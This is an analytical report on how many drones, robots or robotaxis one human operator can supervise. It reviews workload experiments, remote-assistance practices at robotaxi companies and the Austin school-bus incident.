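The study with Wing, a drone-delivery company, did compare different numbers of vehicles per operator. Adams and colleagues had Wing's pilots supervise simulated deliveries over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth. Seven pilots took part, but incorrect simulator settings spoiled one pilot's data.

The pilots used two screens. The left showed Wing's normal display of its drones, with a text weather report in the corner. The right showed a chat window and a live map of crewed aircraft, based on the position signals those aircraft broadcast. Software assigned the deliveries and flew the drones. Pilots could intervene mainly by pausing the system, which stopped new departures but let drones already in the air finish their trips. They were instructed to pause it if the weather became unsuitable, or if a crewed aircraft was below a set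 altitude and either inside the inner circle on the map or heading for it.

Each pilot worked two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first session, three pilots had 10 launch sites ("nests") and an average of 27 drones in the air, and the other three had 24 nests and an average of 31 drones. In the second session, all six had 24 nests and an average of 76 drones, with a peak of 96. The second-session average fell from about 90 in the first week of the study to 62 in the second week, and the researchers could not find out why.

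Every session followed the same order of ten-minute blocks: a quiet period, an encounter with one crewed aircraft, another quiet period, an encounter with two crewed aircraft, a third quiet period and a change to bad weather. The researchers designed the encounters to need watching but no pause, and only the weather required the pilot to act.

Pilots wore a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone and armbands that recorded muscle activity. An algorithm turned the recordings into a workload score from 0 to 100, where scores below 20 counted as underload and scores of 60 or above as overload. Pilots also rated their own workload twice in each block and answered three questions about the situation.

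| Measure | 10 nests, 27 drones | 24 nests, 31 drones | 24 nests, 76 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload score from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own ratings, rescaled to a maximum of 100 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Share of eye fixations on the crewed-aircraft map | 44% | 45% | 54% |
| Share of eye fixations on Wing's drone display | 25% | 21% | 19% |

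Average workload was almost identical at all three levels and well below overload. The pilots' own ratings were even lower. The 18.4 in the last column corresponds to an average of 1.3 on the original scale from 1 to 7.

The eye-tracking results fit Adams's argument well. With more than twice as many drones, pilots spent a smaller share of their fixations on the drones and a larger share on the crewed aircraft that might hit them. When one crewed aircraft came near, pilots clicked, zoomed or looked something up 53 times in ten minutes, compared with 37 times in a quiet period. Their workload score rose slightly too, by about the same amount with few drones as with many.

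The average score in the block with two crewed aircraft was no higher than in the quiet periods, although two should have been harder than one. That was also the block where the number of drones had a measurable effect. In its later minutes, workload rose slightly more with the high drone count, a very small but statistically significant difference. The report's executive summary omits this difference and states that overall workload did not differ significantly.

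### The logarithmic model

Adams and colleagues also tried to predict workload with IMPRINT Pro, a program that simulates the demands of a job task by task. IMPRINT Pro normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra vehicle. They replaced that rule with a logarithmic one:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload, n is the number of drones, and a is the workload of supervising one drone, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. The rate r sets how quickly workload grows. With r = 0.5, each doubling of the fleet adds about 35% of a, so going from 50 drones to 100 adds the same amount of work as going from one to two.

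The formula gives 2.654a for the study's average of 27.3 drones and 3.168a for its average of 76.3, an increase of about 19%. If workload were proportional to the number of drones, it would rise by about 180%.

A logarithm is used because people scan a display efficiently, so the time they need to find something grows more slowly than the number of items. This is reasonable if a drone in trouble stands out on the screen, but less so if the operator has to inspect each drone in turn, as Porat and colleagues' operators did with their paper checklists, because the time then grows in proportion to the number of drones.

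Adams and colleagues chose the value of r using an OFFSET field exercise with two commanders and computer models from an earlier project called A26, not data from Wing's pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded A26 through a group of universities known as ASSURE. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) describes the models, which cover two jobs: supervising up to 100 delivery drones that work independently, and supervising up to 11 drones that cooperate to light controlled fires along a ridge. The FAA's (2021) plans for A26 included a simulation with human participants to validate the models, but the project team dropped it when revising the plan in September 2021, so nobody checked the models against people in that project.

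The full model, which also included the encounters, the weather and the researchers' questions, predicted far too much work. It gave an average workload of 77.8 for the low counts and 91.8 for the high count, which meant pilots should have been overloaded even with 27 drones, but their measured scores were around 29. Adams and colleagues attribute the error to the program's limitations and the lack of accurate models for this kind of job. At face value, the model also predicted too much growth, since the measured scores rose by about 1% between the low and high counts, which would require an r of about 0.01 instead of 0.5.

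A later paper by the same group, *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025), modelled a pilot supervising a large delivery fleet over a city. According to its abstract, the number of drones had a small effect on workload, and other visual and cognitive demands explained most of the changes. The Wing study reached a similar conclusion about the number of drones, but this paper adds only weak support because its team and scenario closely match that study's. If the model also uses the logarithmic rule, a small effect of fleet size is partly built into it.

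### Whether the Wing study debunks the older theory

Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse. They are right about the simplest version of that theory, in which workload grows in proportion to the number of drones. If it had, the average workload score would have risen from 29 to about 81, an increase large enough to detect even in a small sample.

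A smaller increase could easily have gone undetected, because every pilot had the high count second. Pilots said the start of the first session was hardest because they didn't know what to expect. Between the first and last quiet periods of that session, the average score fell from 31.7 to 25.3 in one group and from 34.2 to 24.5 in the other. The logarithmic model's 19% increase would be five to six points, so practice could have hidden all of it.

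Comparing the last quiet period of each session removes some of the effect of practice, since the pilots in the first session had settled in by then. The average score was 24.9 with the low counts and 27.7 with the high count, or 11% higher. That gap is small compared with the normal variation in the scores and may be due to chance, but it is in the direction the older theory predicts. The comparison would have been much clearer if half the pilots had been given the high count first.

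Practice also complicates the finding that pilots did less with more drones. They averaged 263 interactions in the first session and 206 in the second. Most of the difference came from manual lookups and questions to the experimenters, which totaled 289 across all pilots in the first session and 38 in the second. Without these, the averages are 214 and 199.

The study's statistics also do not establish that the number of drones has no effect. Adams and colleagues predicted this result and took finding few significant differences as confirmation, but a test can miss a real difference. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers should say in advance how large an effect would matter and then test whether the data rule it out. Adams and colleagues calculated that six pilots gave them an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of one kind, so they could well have missed smaller ones.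 The comparison between 10 and 24 nests had only three pilots in each group.

The questions about the situation were easy. One asked which aircraft was behaving most erratically, and the researchers accepted any crewed aircraft on the map when there was no encounter. The other two asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status, or expected its operability to change, in the next few minutes. The right answer to both was almost always "No". None asked about a particular drone, so a pilot could have scored over 90% without knowing what any of the drones were doing.

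The weather block was a better test, since pilots had to notice something and act on it. In the first session, the new report differed from the old one only in its time stamp and one group of characters, which changed from 16012KT to 17022KT because the wind had risen from 12 knots to 22. More than two minutes later, four of the six pilots had not paused deliveries, and three of them had apparently still not done so after more than five.

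The researchers hadn't told the first two pilots when to expect a new weather report, but that can explain at most two of the four lapses. The display also contributed. Wing's normal weather tools show only real conditions, so the researchers typed the report on a slide, where nothing drew attention to the update. Pilots did much better in the second session, despite having more drones, so the number of drones did not cause the problem.

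This supports Adams's claim that other things matter more than the number of vehicles per operator, but it weakens the idea that normal workload means good supervision. The pilots who missed the weather had normal workload scores and answered most questions about the situation correctly. They resemble the operators in the MIT drone experiment, who failed to notice waiting vehicles for most of the time those vehicles waited. Performance in the first session would have looked poor if it had been measured by whether pilots paused deliveries promptly.

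The most important limitation is that no drone failed during the experiment. A crewed aircraft or a change in the wind affects the whole fleet, and the pilot has the same single response whether there are 27 drones or 76. Adding drones could therefore create almost no extra work. ASSURE's researchers had written 38 scenarios for unexpected events in drone delivery, and the Wing study used three kinds of event. Including drone failures at a realistic rate would have tested the theory much more directly, particularly if two drones sometimes failed together.

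Adams and colleagues describe this first phase as a baseline of factors they expected to have little effect. They planned a second phase to vary area size, drone density and differences in geography, which they think are more likely to affect pilots. As of December 2026, no results from that phase appear to be public.

### Four aircraft can be harder than 76

The same researchers later ran a study in which certified pilots supervised only four aircraft, and performance did get worse. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, published in October 2025, describes a simulated wildfire near Sisters, Oregon, where large uncrewed aircraft drop water or retardant. An "air boss" gives orders by radio. To launch an aircraft, the pilot selects it, arms it, sends the take-off command, then holds down a radio button to confirm. Meanwhile, the pilot listens to the crews of other aircraft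 and changes the flight paths of the uncrewed ones to avoid collisions.

The pilots managed the four aircraft successfully overall, but they did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the area at the same time from distant places. In the Wing study, two intruders barely affected workload. The difference is probably because Wing's pilots only had to watch the intruders and decide whether to pause, while the firefighting pilots had to reroute individual aircraft and answer the radio at the same time. The number of aircraft would have been a very poor guide to which job was harder. But each aircraft took more work in the firefighting job, and in such a job a fifth or sixth would probably make a difference.

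Radio calls are interruptions, which NASA researchers have been studying for a working group on operations in which a few people supervise many aircraft. Chancey and Politowicz list voice messages, text messages and troubleshooting a single vehicle among the interruptions that take an operator's attention away from the rest of the fleet. During an interruption, the operator's memory of the other vehicles fades, and the operator may not notice changes in them after returning to them. In an earlier experiment they cite, experts who concentrated more on a chat window did worse at supervising several vehicles.

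Their own experiment varies the number of vehicles (two or four) separately from the length and frequency of interruptions, and every participant experiences all the conditions. This should show whether four vehicles with few interruptions are easier to supervise than two with many. When they presented the plan in October 2024, eight of the intended 30 participants had taken part and there were no results. The working group is also still developing its measures. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* reports that in 2025 one subgroup was preparing a framework for evaluating workload, system performance and safety.

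The Wing study provides little evidence about communication, which is central to Adams's argument. Pilots did not have to answer the chat window and gave it less than 1% of their fixations. They also did not talk to staff at the nests, as they do in their real job.

### When the operator has to keep track of individual vehicles

The number of vehicles, or at least a sudden change in it, matters more when the operator has to follow each one. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

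Changing the number of drones by two or four from one clip to the next had no clear effect on accuracy. Accuracy was lower after an increase of eight, and higher after a decrease of eight, than when the previous clip had shown the same number. The pattern seemed to continue with changes of 12. Participants described large increases as stressful, and one said that they hurt performance.

After a small increase, participants seemed to find the new size no harder, and often easier, than the same size without a change, while a small decrease tended to leave workload higher than normal for the new size. This difference disappeared after large changes, and Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people start afresh.

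Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often report a missing drone, so their task measures people's ability to track many things and doesn't represent a real job. In the Wing study, by contrast, pilots did not need to track individual drones, and the simulation had usually been running for half an hour before the high-count session began. A delivery fleet that suddenly took over another operator's drones would be a harder test than one that grew gradually.

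Good support can also improve performance without changing the number of vehicles. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built software that advises an operator on what to do next. Each operator had 20 minutes to find people in a simulated town using six drones. The drones scanned their areas automatically, but a drone that detected a possible person stopped and waited for the operator to check the image. Drones also broke down and needed the operator's help.

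To identify useful actions, the software started with recordings of a few people doing the task. It made small changes to their decisions and simulated the results, producing about 1,000 artificial missions. A machine-learning model trained on these missions then estimated the long-term benefit of each possible action. The operator saw the three with the highest estimates and was free to ignore them.

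With the advice, operators found 20% more targets and the drones searched 26.2% more of the area. NASA-TLX workload ratings were similar, at 57.5 with advice and 58.9 without. Much of the benefit may have come from changes to how the drones searched, such as their height or the confidence threshold for raising an alert. Operators made these changes an average of 6.75 times with advice and 2.25 times without it. Half the operators had the advice first and half had it second, so practice is a less likely explanation here than in the Wing study.

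These results show that performance with six drones can vary, but not that a larger fleet would be just as manageable. Operators estimated that they could handle an average of 7.5 drones well with advice and 6.8 without. Both estimates are far below 76, probably because these drones kept stopping for the operator to make a decision. The alerts also caused problems in an early version, where Barr and colleagues put them in a separate tab from the software's advice. Operators felt so much pressure to respond to the alerts that they often missed important advice.

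## The view that vehicles should ask for help instead of being watched

Barr and colleagues' drones stopped and alerted the operator whenever they detected a possible person. Robotaxi companies run whole fleets in a similar way, with cars sending requests for help to a shared pool of remote agents. On this view, the number of vehicles per operator matters less than how often the vehicles request help and how long each response takes.

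The drone research supports this design. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, most of the time that drones spent waiting passed before the operator noticed the problem. A vehicle that sends its own request should avoid most of that delay, and its operator doesn't have to watch for hours when nothing is happening. But an operator who waits for requests will not catch the failure that Philip Koopman worries about, in which a car misinterprets its situation and doesn't detect the error.

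In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo rejected the comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow each flight from start to finish. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car until software assigns it to them. Zoox wrote that its remote staff do monitor the fleet, but get involved in a car's decisions only when the car requests it.

### One request from start to finish

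Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. Together with the company's letter, it shows how a request proceeds:

1. The car's software sends a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. Waymo's cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of request.
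3. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The agent answers the question. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
5. The software weighs the answer against what its sensors detect and decides what to do. The agent returns to the pool.

The software remains in control of the car throughout. It usually resolves the question before the agent replies, possibly because the scene has changed.

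The car can also reject or postpone a suggestion. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. If a car stops and remote advice cannot get it moving again, Waymo may have to send someone to drive it away.

Requests vary a lot in difficulty. For some, an agent only has to check whether a car is empty or clean. At the other extreme, a specialised team in the United States handles collisions, which involves talking to passengers and police and arranging a tow truck. One collision could easily take an agent longer than dozens of questions about cones.

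Agents at other companies do somewhat different jobs. Motional's cars come to a safe stop and propose a plan, which the agent can approve or replace with a different one, such as making two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. May Mobility's agents approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. Approving a plan can be quicker than making one, but the agent still has to notice when the plan is bad.

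### What 43 vehicles per agent means

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio is not comparable to the nine cars that one person watched in Bogg and Birrell's simulation, because that person had to monitor all nine continuously, while a Waymo agent attends to a car only after a request arrives.

Waymo does not publish the number of requests, but hypothetical request rates show that the ratio is a poor measure of an agent's workload. In these examples, the fleet drives a total of 24,000 miles each hour (its average in February), each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds, and agents answer one request in 1,000 wrongly.

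| Average distance between requests | Requests per hour | Agents busy at an average moment, out of 70 | Wrong answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 4,800 | 40 | 115 |
| 50 miles | 480 | 4 | 12 |
| 500 miles | 48 | 0.4 | 1 |

All three rows are compatible with 43 vehicles per agent. In the first, agents are busy 57% of the time, not far below the 70% above which operators did worse in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. In the last, they have almost nothing to do. The 70 people on duty may reflect a fairly high request rate, but Waymo also needs staff for busy periods, different types of request, and four separate sites that can take over from one another.

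Waymo's fleet has grown considerably since February, to about 4,000 vehicles in October, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026), which also reports a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) adds a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Ridership has grown too. Regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) put it at about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. In February, Waymo gave just over 400,000 a week in all its cities.

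No newer count of agents appears to be public, so the current ratio is unknown. At February's ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because software improvements have reduced requests per mile. For 70 agents to handle 20,000 vehicles without each doing more work than in February, requests per mile would have to fall by 85%, assuming each vehicle drives as much as before.

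### A fleet that stopped watching its robots

Woowa Brothers, which runs the food-delivery platform Baemin, began using pavement robots to deliver orders from a store in Seoul's Gangnam district in February 2025. At first, one operator could handle two or three robots. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) reports that this number had passed ten by April 2026. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that one operator can now oversee more than 20, and that the company attributes the gains to giving operators specific tasks when a robot needs help instead of having them watch every robot.

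These figures come from a company announcement on 2 December 2026, and no study supporting them appears to be public. The robots also improved while the job was changing. Operators now intervene about one-eighth as often per delivery as they did at the start, and the robots travel 99.2% of their distance without intervention.

Fewer interventions per delivery probably do not explain the whole increase. The original four robots drove 56 km a month in total, or 14 km each. The present fleet of about 20 drives 7,000 km a month, or roughly 350 km each. Since each robot makes far more deliveries than before, it probably needs more interventions per month. This suggests that watching the robots took up much of the operators' time at the start, and that ending it contributed meaningfully to the increase. However, the company could hardly have stopped watching the robots if they still got into trouble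 as often on each trip.

Supervising 20 robots is also less demanding than it sounds. The service runs 14 hours a day, so the fleet covers about 17 km in an average hour. If a robot moves at 5 km/h (an assumption), only three or four are moving at any one time on average. Because 20 robots are roughly the entire fleet, the announcement doesn't show how one operator would cope with 40.

The 99.2% figure is a poor measure of the operator's work because it is based on distance. The remaining 0.8% is 56 km a month, or about 11 hours of travel at 5 km/h, but a robot that waits five minutes at a blocked pavement for an answer covers no distance. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests per hour or the minutes of operator time per request, which would be much more informative.

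### What the companies do not disclose

The critics' case against robotaxi companies centres on the same gap. Senator Edward J. Markey's office could not get intervention rates from any of the seven companies, and published its findings on 31 March 2026. Markey also urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

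The companies gave several reasons for refusing. Waymo called request rates a trade secret and wrote that the raw number is "not material" to judging its software, partly because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility wrote that companies do not measure interventions in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead.

May Mobility's point is reasonable, because a company whose cars ask about litter on the seats would appear to need more help than one whose cars ask only about blocked roads. That is a reason for companies to agree on definitions, but it doesn't justify withholding the numbers. Motional has disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These percentages reveal little about the total number of interactions, since a category's share can fall either because there are fewer interactions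 of that kind or because there are more of other kinds.

Judging whether 43 vehicles per agent is cautious or reckless requires knowing how many requests of each type the cars make per mile, how long agents take to answer, how often agents are wrong, and how often the car rejects a wrong answer. None of these figures is public. Motional wrote that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not cover wrong answers that did no harm.

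Markey's office also compared delays in communication between cars and agents, and found that they varied widely.

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | Not reported |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 from agent to car | Not reported |
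| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The threshold for assistance is probably much higher. If an agent takes five seconds to answer a question about cones, an extra tenth of a second in each direction makes the wait 5.2 seconds, and a car that can wait safely for five seconds can almost certainly wait that long. The office's more serious objection is that the companies assume a car can always reach a safe stop without help. If it cannot, a reply after five seconds could be too late.

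Delay matters more at Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose operators may drive a car remotely. They normally give advice or simple commands, such as changing the destination, restarting the car's systems or moving the car a short distance forwards or backwards. Remote driving is a last resort, which Tesla says is for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for emergency services or its own field staff.

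At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so an operator whose video is delayed by that much sees a pedestrian 1.3 metres further away than the pedestrian really is. The low speed makes this much less dangerous than it would be in ordinary traffic, and Tesla says it checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands. But it gave Markey's office no figures for the delay, which matters more for its operators than for anyone else's.

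Waymo has a more restricted tool for a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

### The Austin school bus

The best-documented mistake by a remote agent happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has no central divider, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus displaying these signals. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

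An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle drove past on its own side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

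The software had detected the problem, stopped the car in the right place and sent the agent a sensible question. The agent then made the wrong decision. The car had been obeying the law until the agent replied, so the intervention made the outcome worse. A measure based only on how quickly agents complete requests would have recorded this one as a success.

The case also complicates the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Software can compare a suggested path with sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. Checking the answer to a factual question is harder when the software requested it because its own data left the matter uncertain. The lane ahead of the car may well have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The NTSB has not explained why the software accepted the answer.

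Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence might have caused the error. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain it. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds does not explain it either, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

The NTSB's account leaves out most of what would help explain the mistake, including how many requests the agent had handled that morning, how long the agent took to answer, what training the agent had received, and whether the flashing lights were clearly visible in the video. Overwork, boredom or a poor view could each have caused the error. It is also unknown how often agents answer this question correctly, or whether the car would have stayed put without a reply. As of December 2026, the NTSB does not appear to have published a probable cause.

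Remote agents are probably not the whole reason that Waymo cars pass school buses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to fix a software defect that could make a car pass a bus after slowing or stopping for it. On 9 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, and that Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March. The number of these cars that asked an agent for help is not public.

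### How the form of a request affects the operator

The Austin agent had to answer a single yes-or-no question. Guiding a car through road works can take much longer, and another car may ask for help in the meantime. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how well people cope with several such requests at once when using each of three ways to guide the cars.

The 23 participants had an average age of 24 and no experience of remote operation. They used a single monitor to guide simulated cars through road works on a three-lane road. With each of the three methods, each participant completed trials of one, two, three and four simultaneous requests, or 30 requests across all methods. They had 120 seconds to resolve the requests in each trial. Each car had to travel 600 metres, and the software had already planned the first 200. The cars controlled their own speed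 and avoided collisions, but a car left waiting for too long would cause a traffic jam.

| Method | What the operator does | Fewest inputs per car at the standard zoom | Workload (out of 20) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | Picks one of up to three paths suggested by the software | 3 | 6.1 | 82 |
| Waypoint guidance | Clicks a series of points for the car to follow | 7 | 8.0 | 65 |
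| Trajectory guidance | Draws the path by dragging the mouse | 10 | 9.7 | 58 |

Workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Switching from picking paths to drawing them added almost as much workload as going from one request to four. Participants missed more requests as the number rose, and misses increased much more steeply when they drew the paths. Cars waited longest for attention with drawn paths and least with suggested ones, whatever the number of requests.

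These results partly support the companies' case, since one person can help more cars when software does more of the planning. They also show that operators' attention is still a limit when requests replace monitoring. Participants hardly looked at the list of waiting requests, and with two or more cars they spent around 30% of their viewing time on a second car they could watch but not control.

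Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be suitable, and that two may be ideal because, they say, satisfaction peaked there. In suggesting two, they seem to have misread their own scale, on which lower scores mean greater satisfaction. The only significant difference they report between numbers of requests is that one request scored lower than two, so participants were more satisfied with one.

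Handling four simultaneous requests is also very different from serving a fleet of four cars. If cars rarely need help, an agent could serve dozens of them and seldom have two requests at once, except when something like a power cut affects many cars together. The trials were short and the participants were fresh, so the experiment did not test fatigue over a full shift. It also had no communication delay and used only one kind of road works.

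The most important limitation is that the path-planning software always offered at least one path that worked. Participants could therefore do well by trusting it, and the experiment did not test whether they would notice if every suggestion was wrong. Colley and colleagues recommend that operators choose from suggested paths by default and use waypoints when no suggestion is suitable.

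## Whether fewer vehicles mean better interventions

Giving each operator fewer vehicles may lead to better or worse decisions. Someone with three cars can check each one more often than someone with nine, and has more time to notice that the software's suggestion is wrong. But an operator with little to do may stop paying attention, or may start interfering with vehicles that would have managed without help.

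### Three, five, seven and nine cars

The most direct test is the Coventry experiment by Bogg and Birrell, in which participants only monitored the cars. Each participant did four 15-minute trials, one with each fleet size. The order varied between participants, so practice should not have favoured any fleet size, whereas in the Wing study it may have favoured the larger fleet.

According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, situation awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With only three cars, participants tended to micromanage. They often misjudged which stops needed help, and handed over cars that would have driven on by themselves.

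Published accounts conflict on how well people monitored nine cars. The paper's abstract states that people could manage temporary surges of up to nine "without significant performance degradation". Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably" with nine, and puts the safe number at up to five. Both could be true if average scores fell but varied too much between people for the fall to be statistically significant. The researchers chose their sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. Every trial lasted 15 minutes, so the study did not test whether people can monitor five cars for longer than nine.

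Coventry University suggests that three cars were not challenging enough and made some operators over-alert. Bogg and Birrell think unnecessary interventions in general happen because a stationary car stays on people's minds as an unfinished task (the Zeigarnik effect) and because acting feels more responsible than waiting (action bias). Both tendencies could be stronger with three cars, when operators have fewer other things to look at.

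Timing might be a simpler explanation for the difference. The average stop lasted about 20 seconds, and participants took an average of 13 seconds to respond. Someone with three cars probably sees most stops from the beginning and may decide to act before the car moves off. Someone with nine may not get to a stopped car until it is already moving again, and so not intervene. In that case, the busier operators made fewer needless interventions because they were slower, not because they had better judgment. A slow response is harmless at a traffic light but could be dangerous when a car needs help at once.

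The number of problems also rose with the number of cars. Stops meant to prompt an intervention came roughly every 200 seconds for participants with three cars and every 67 seconds for participants with nine. People told to look for problems may start to see them in ordinary stops if they find few real ones. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of having fewer cars to watch.

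Supervising three cars may still be safer than supervising five, even if it causes more unnecessary interventions. Needless handovers did no harm in this experiment, because the second operator did not exist and the cars were video recordings. In a real service, each needless handover would take up a colleague's time and could delay help for another car, but that is usually less harmful than leaving a stuck car without help. A company that cares mainly about missed problems could reasonably accept some micro-management. Participants' awareness was better with five cars, which is stronger evidence against three. However, the participants were new to monitoring, and experienced operators might find it easier to leave a car alone.

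### Following the car's own message

The Coventry participants nearly always did what the car's text message implied, so their success depended heavily on the messages being right.

Suppose that operators followed the messages at the same rates as the participants, even when a message was wrong, and let s be the share of cars in trouble that ask for help. Operators would respond to 92% of the cars that ask and to 6% of those that do not:

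share of cars in trouble that get help = 0.92 × s + 0.06 × (1 − s)

| Cars in trouble that ask for help | Cars in trouble that get help |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 50% | 49% |

In this calculation, an operator adds almost nothing to the car's own ability to detect that it is in trouble. Cutting the number of cars per operator from nine to five would not help much unless operators used the extra time to check whether the messages were true.

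Real operators would probably do better than 6% with a silent car, because they also notice how long it has been stopped. In the experiment, the length of a stop accounted for about 69% of the variation between stops in how often participants intervened. The design may explain some of this, since the stops meant to prompt an intervention were much longer than the harmless ones, which averaged 19 seconds. But even among the harmless stops, those where participants intervened were longer, averaging 30 seconds.

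A stopwatch therefore gives operators some protection against a car that gets stuck without sending a help request, but none against a car that misreads the road and keeps driving, because that car never stops.

Long harmless stops cause the opposite mistake, unnecessary intervention. Stops for passengers caused the most unnecessary interventions and averaged 45 seconds, compared with 21 seconds at traffic lights and 12 seconds for pedestrians in the road. One participant said that the longer they went without news, the easier it became to believe that the car had malfunctioned. Others asked for cameras inside the car or messages about the passengers' progress. These participants had enough attention but too little information, and supervising fewer cars would not have shown them whether a passenger was still loading luggage.

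The amber alert border seems to have reassured participants. Bogg and Birrell think it showed them that the software had detected the stop, which would explain why people intervened more often when the border stayed green. They recommend that a car send a confirming message when it is performing as expected, and no message when its software is uncertain. This should reduce needless interventions, but software that fails to detect its own error would also send the confirming message. The operator might then notice the problem much later than a driver stuck behind the car.

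The experiment included some cars that stopped without giving a reason, and some that stayed stopped after the light turned green. A separate intervention rate for these cars would show much better how people cope when a car doesn't ask for help, but the follow-up paper combines their results with those for cars that did ask.

### Two cars or five

Research at North Carolina State University suggests a lower number of vehicles per operator than the Coventry experiment does. In *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles*, Shoffner and Feng (2024) asked participants to detect automation failures in simulated cars. Participants were about as accurate with two cars as with one, but their workload was higher. In NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* (2026), Jing Feng, a professor of human factors psychology, says that remote operators monitor two vehicles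 very well but do significantly worse with four.

Four is fewer than the five cars that suited the Coventry participants best. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. In Coventry, a border, a text message and a stopwatch drew attention to each stop, and the participant only had to decide whether to hand the car over. Operators who have to find failures without such help should reach their limit with fewer cars. In Porat and colleagues' study, operators could likewise monitor five or 15 aircraft depending on the display. A recommended number of cars is therefore of little use without a description of what the screen shows.

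The choice of vehicles matters as well as the number. Feng warns against giving one operator two vehicles that are close together, because a single event, such as another driver behaving erratically, could put both in difficulty at once. However, the operator only has to understand the traffic situation once when vehicles are close together, and Porat and colleagues found that one person did better than a team when the video feeds overlapped. Which effect is larger probably depends on how quickly the operator has to act. A shared scene makes a slow-moving situation easier to follow but is little help when the operator has to make two urgent decisions in the same five seconds.

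Feng and colleagues propose a "proactive" form of remote operation, in which operators receive more information from the vehicles and watch them more closely to anticipate problems. This is almost the opposite of waiting for vehicles to request help, and it would need far more operators. They might notice problems that a car fails to detect, but they would also have to concentrate for hours on vehicles that rarely go wrong. The researchers have not yet tested the approach.

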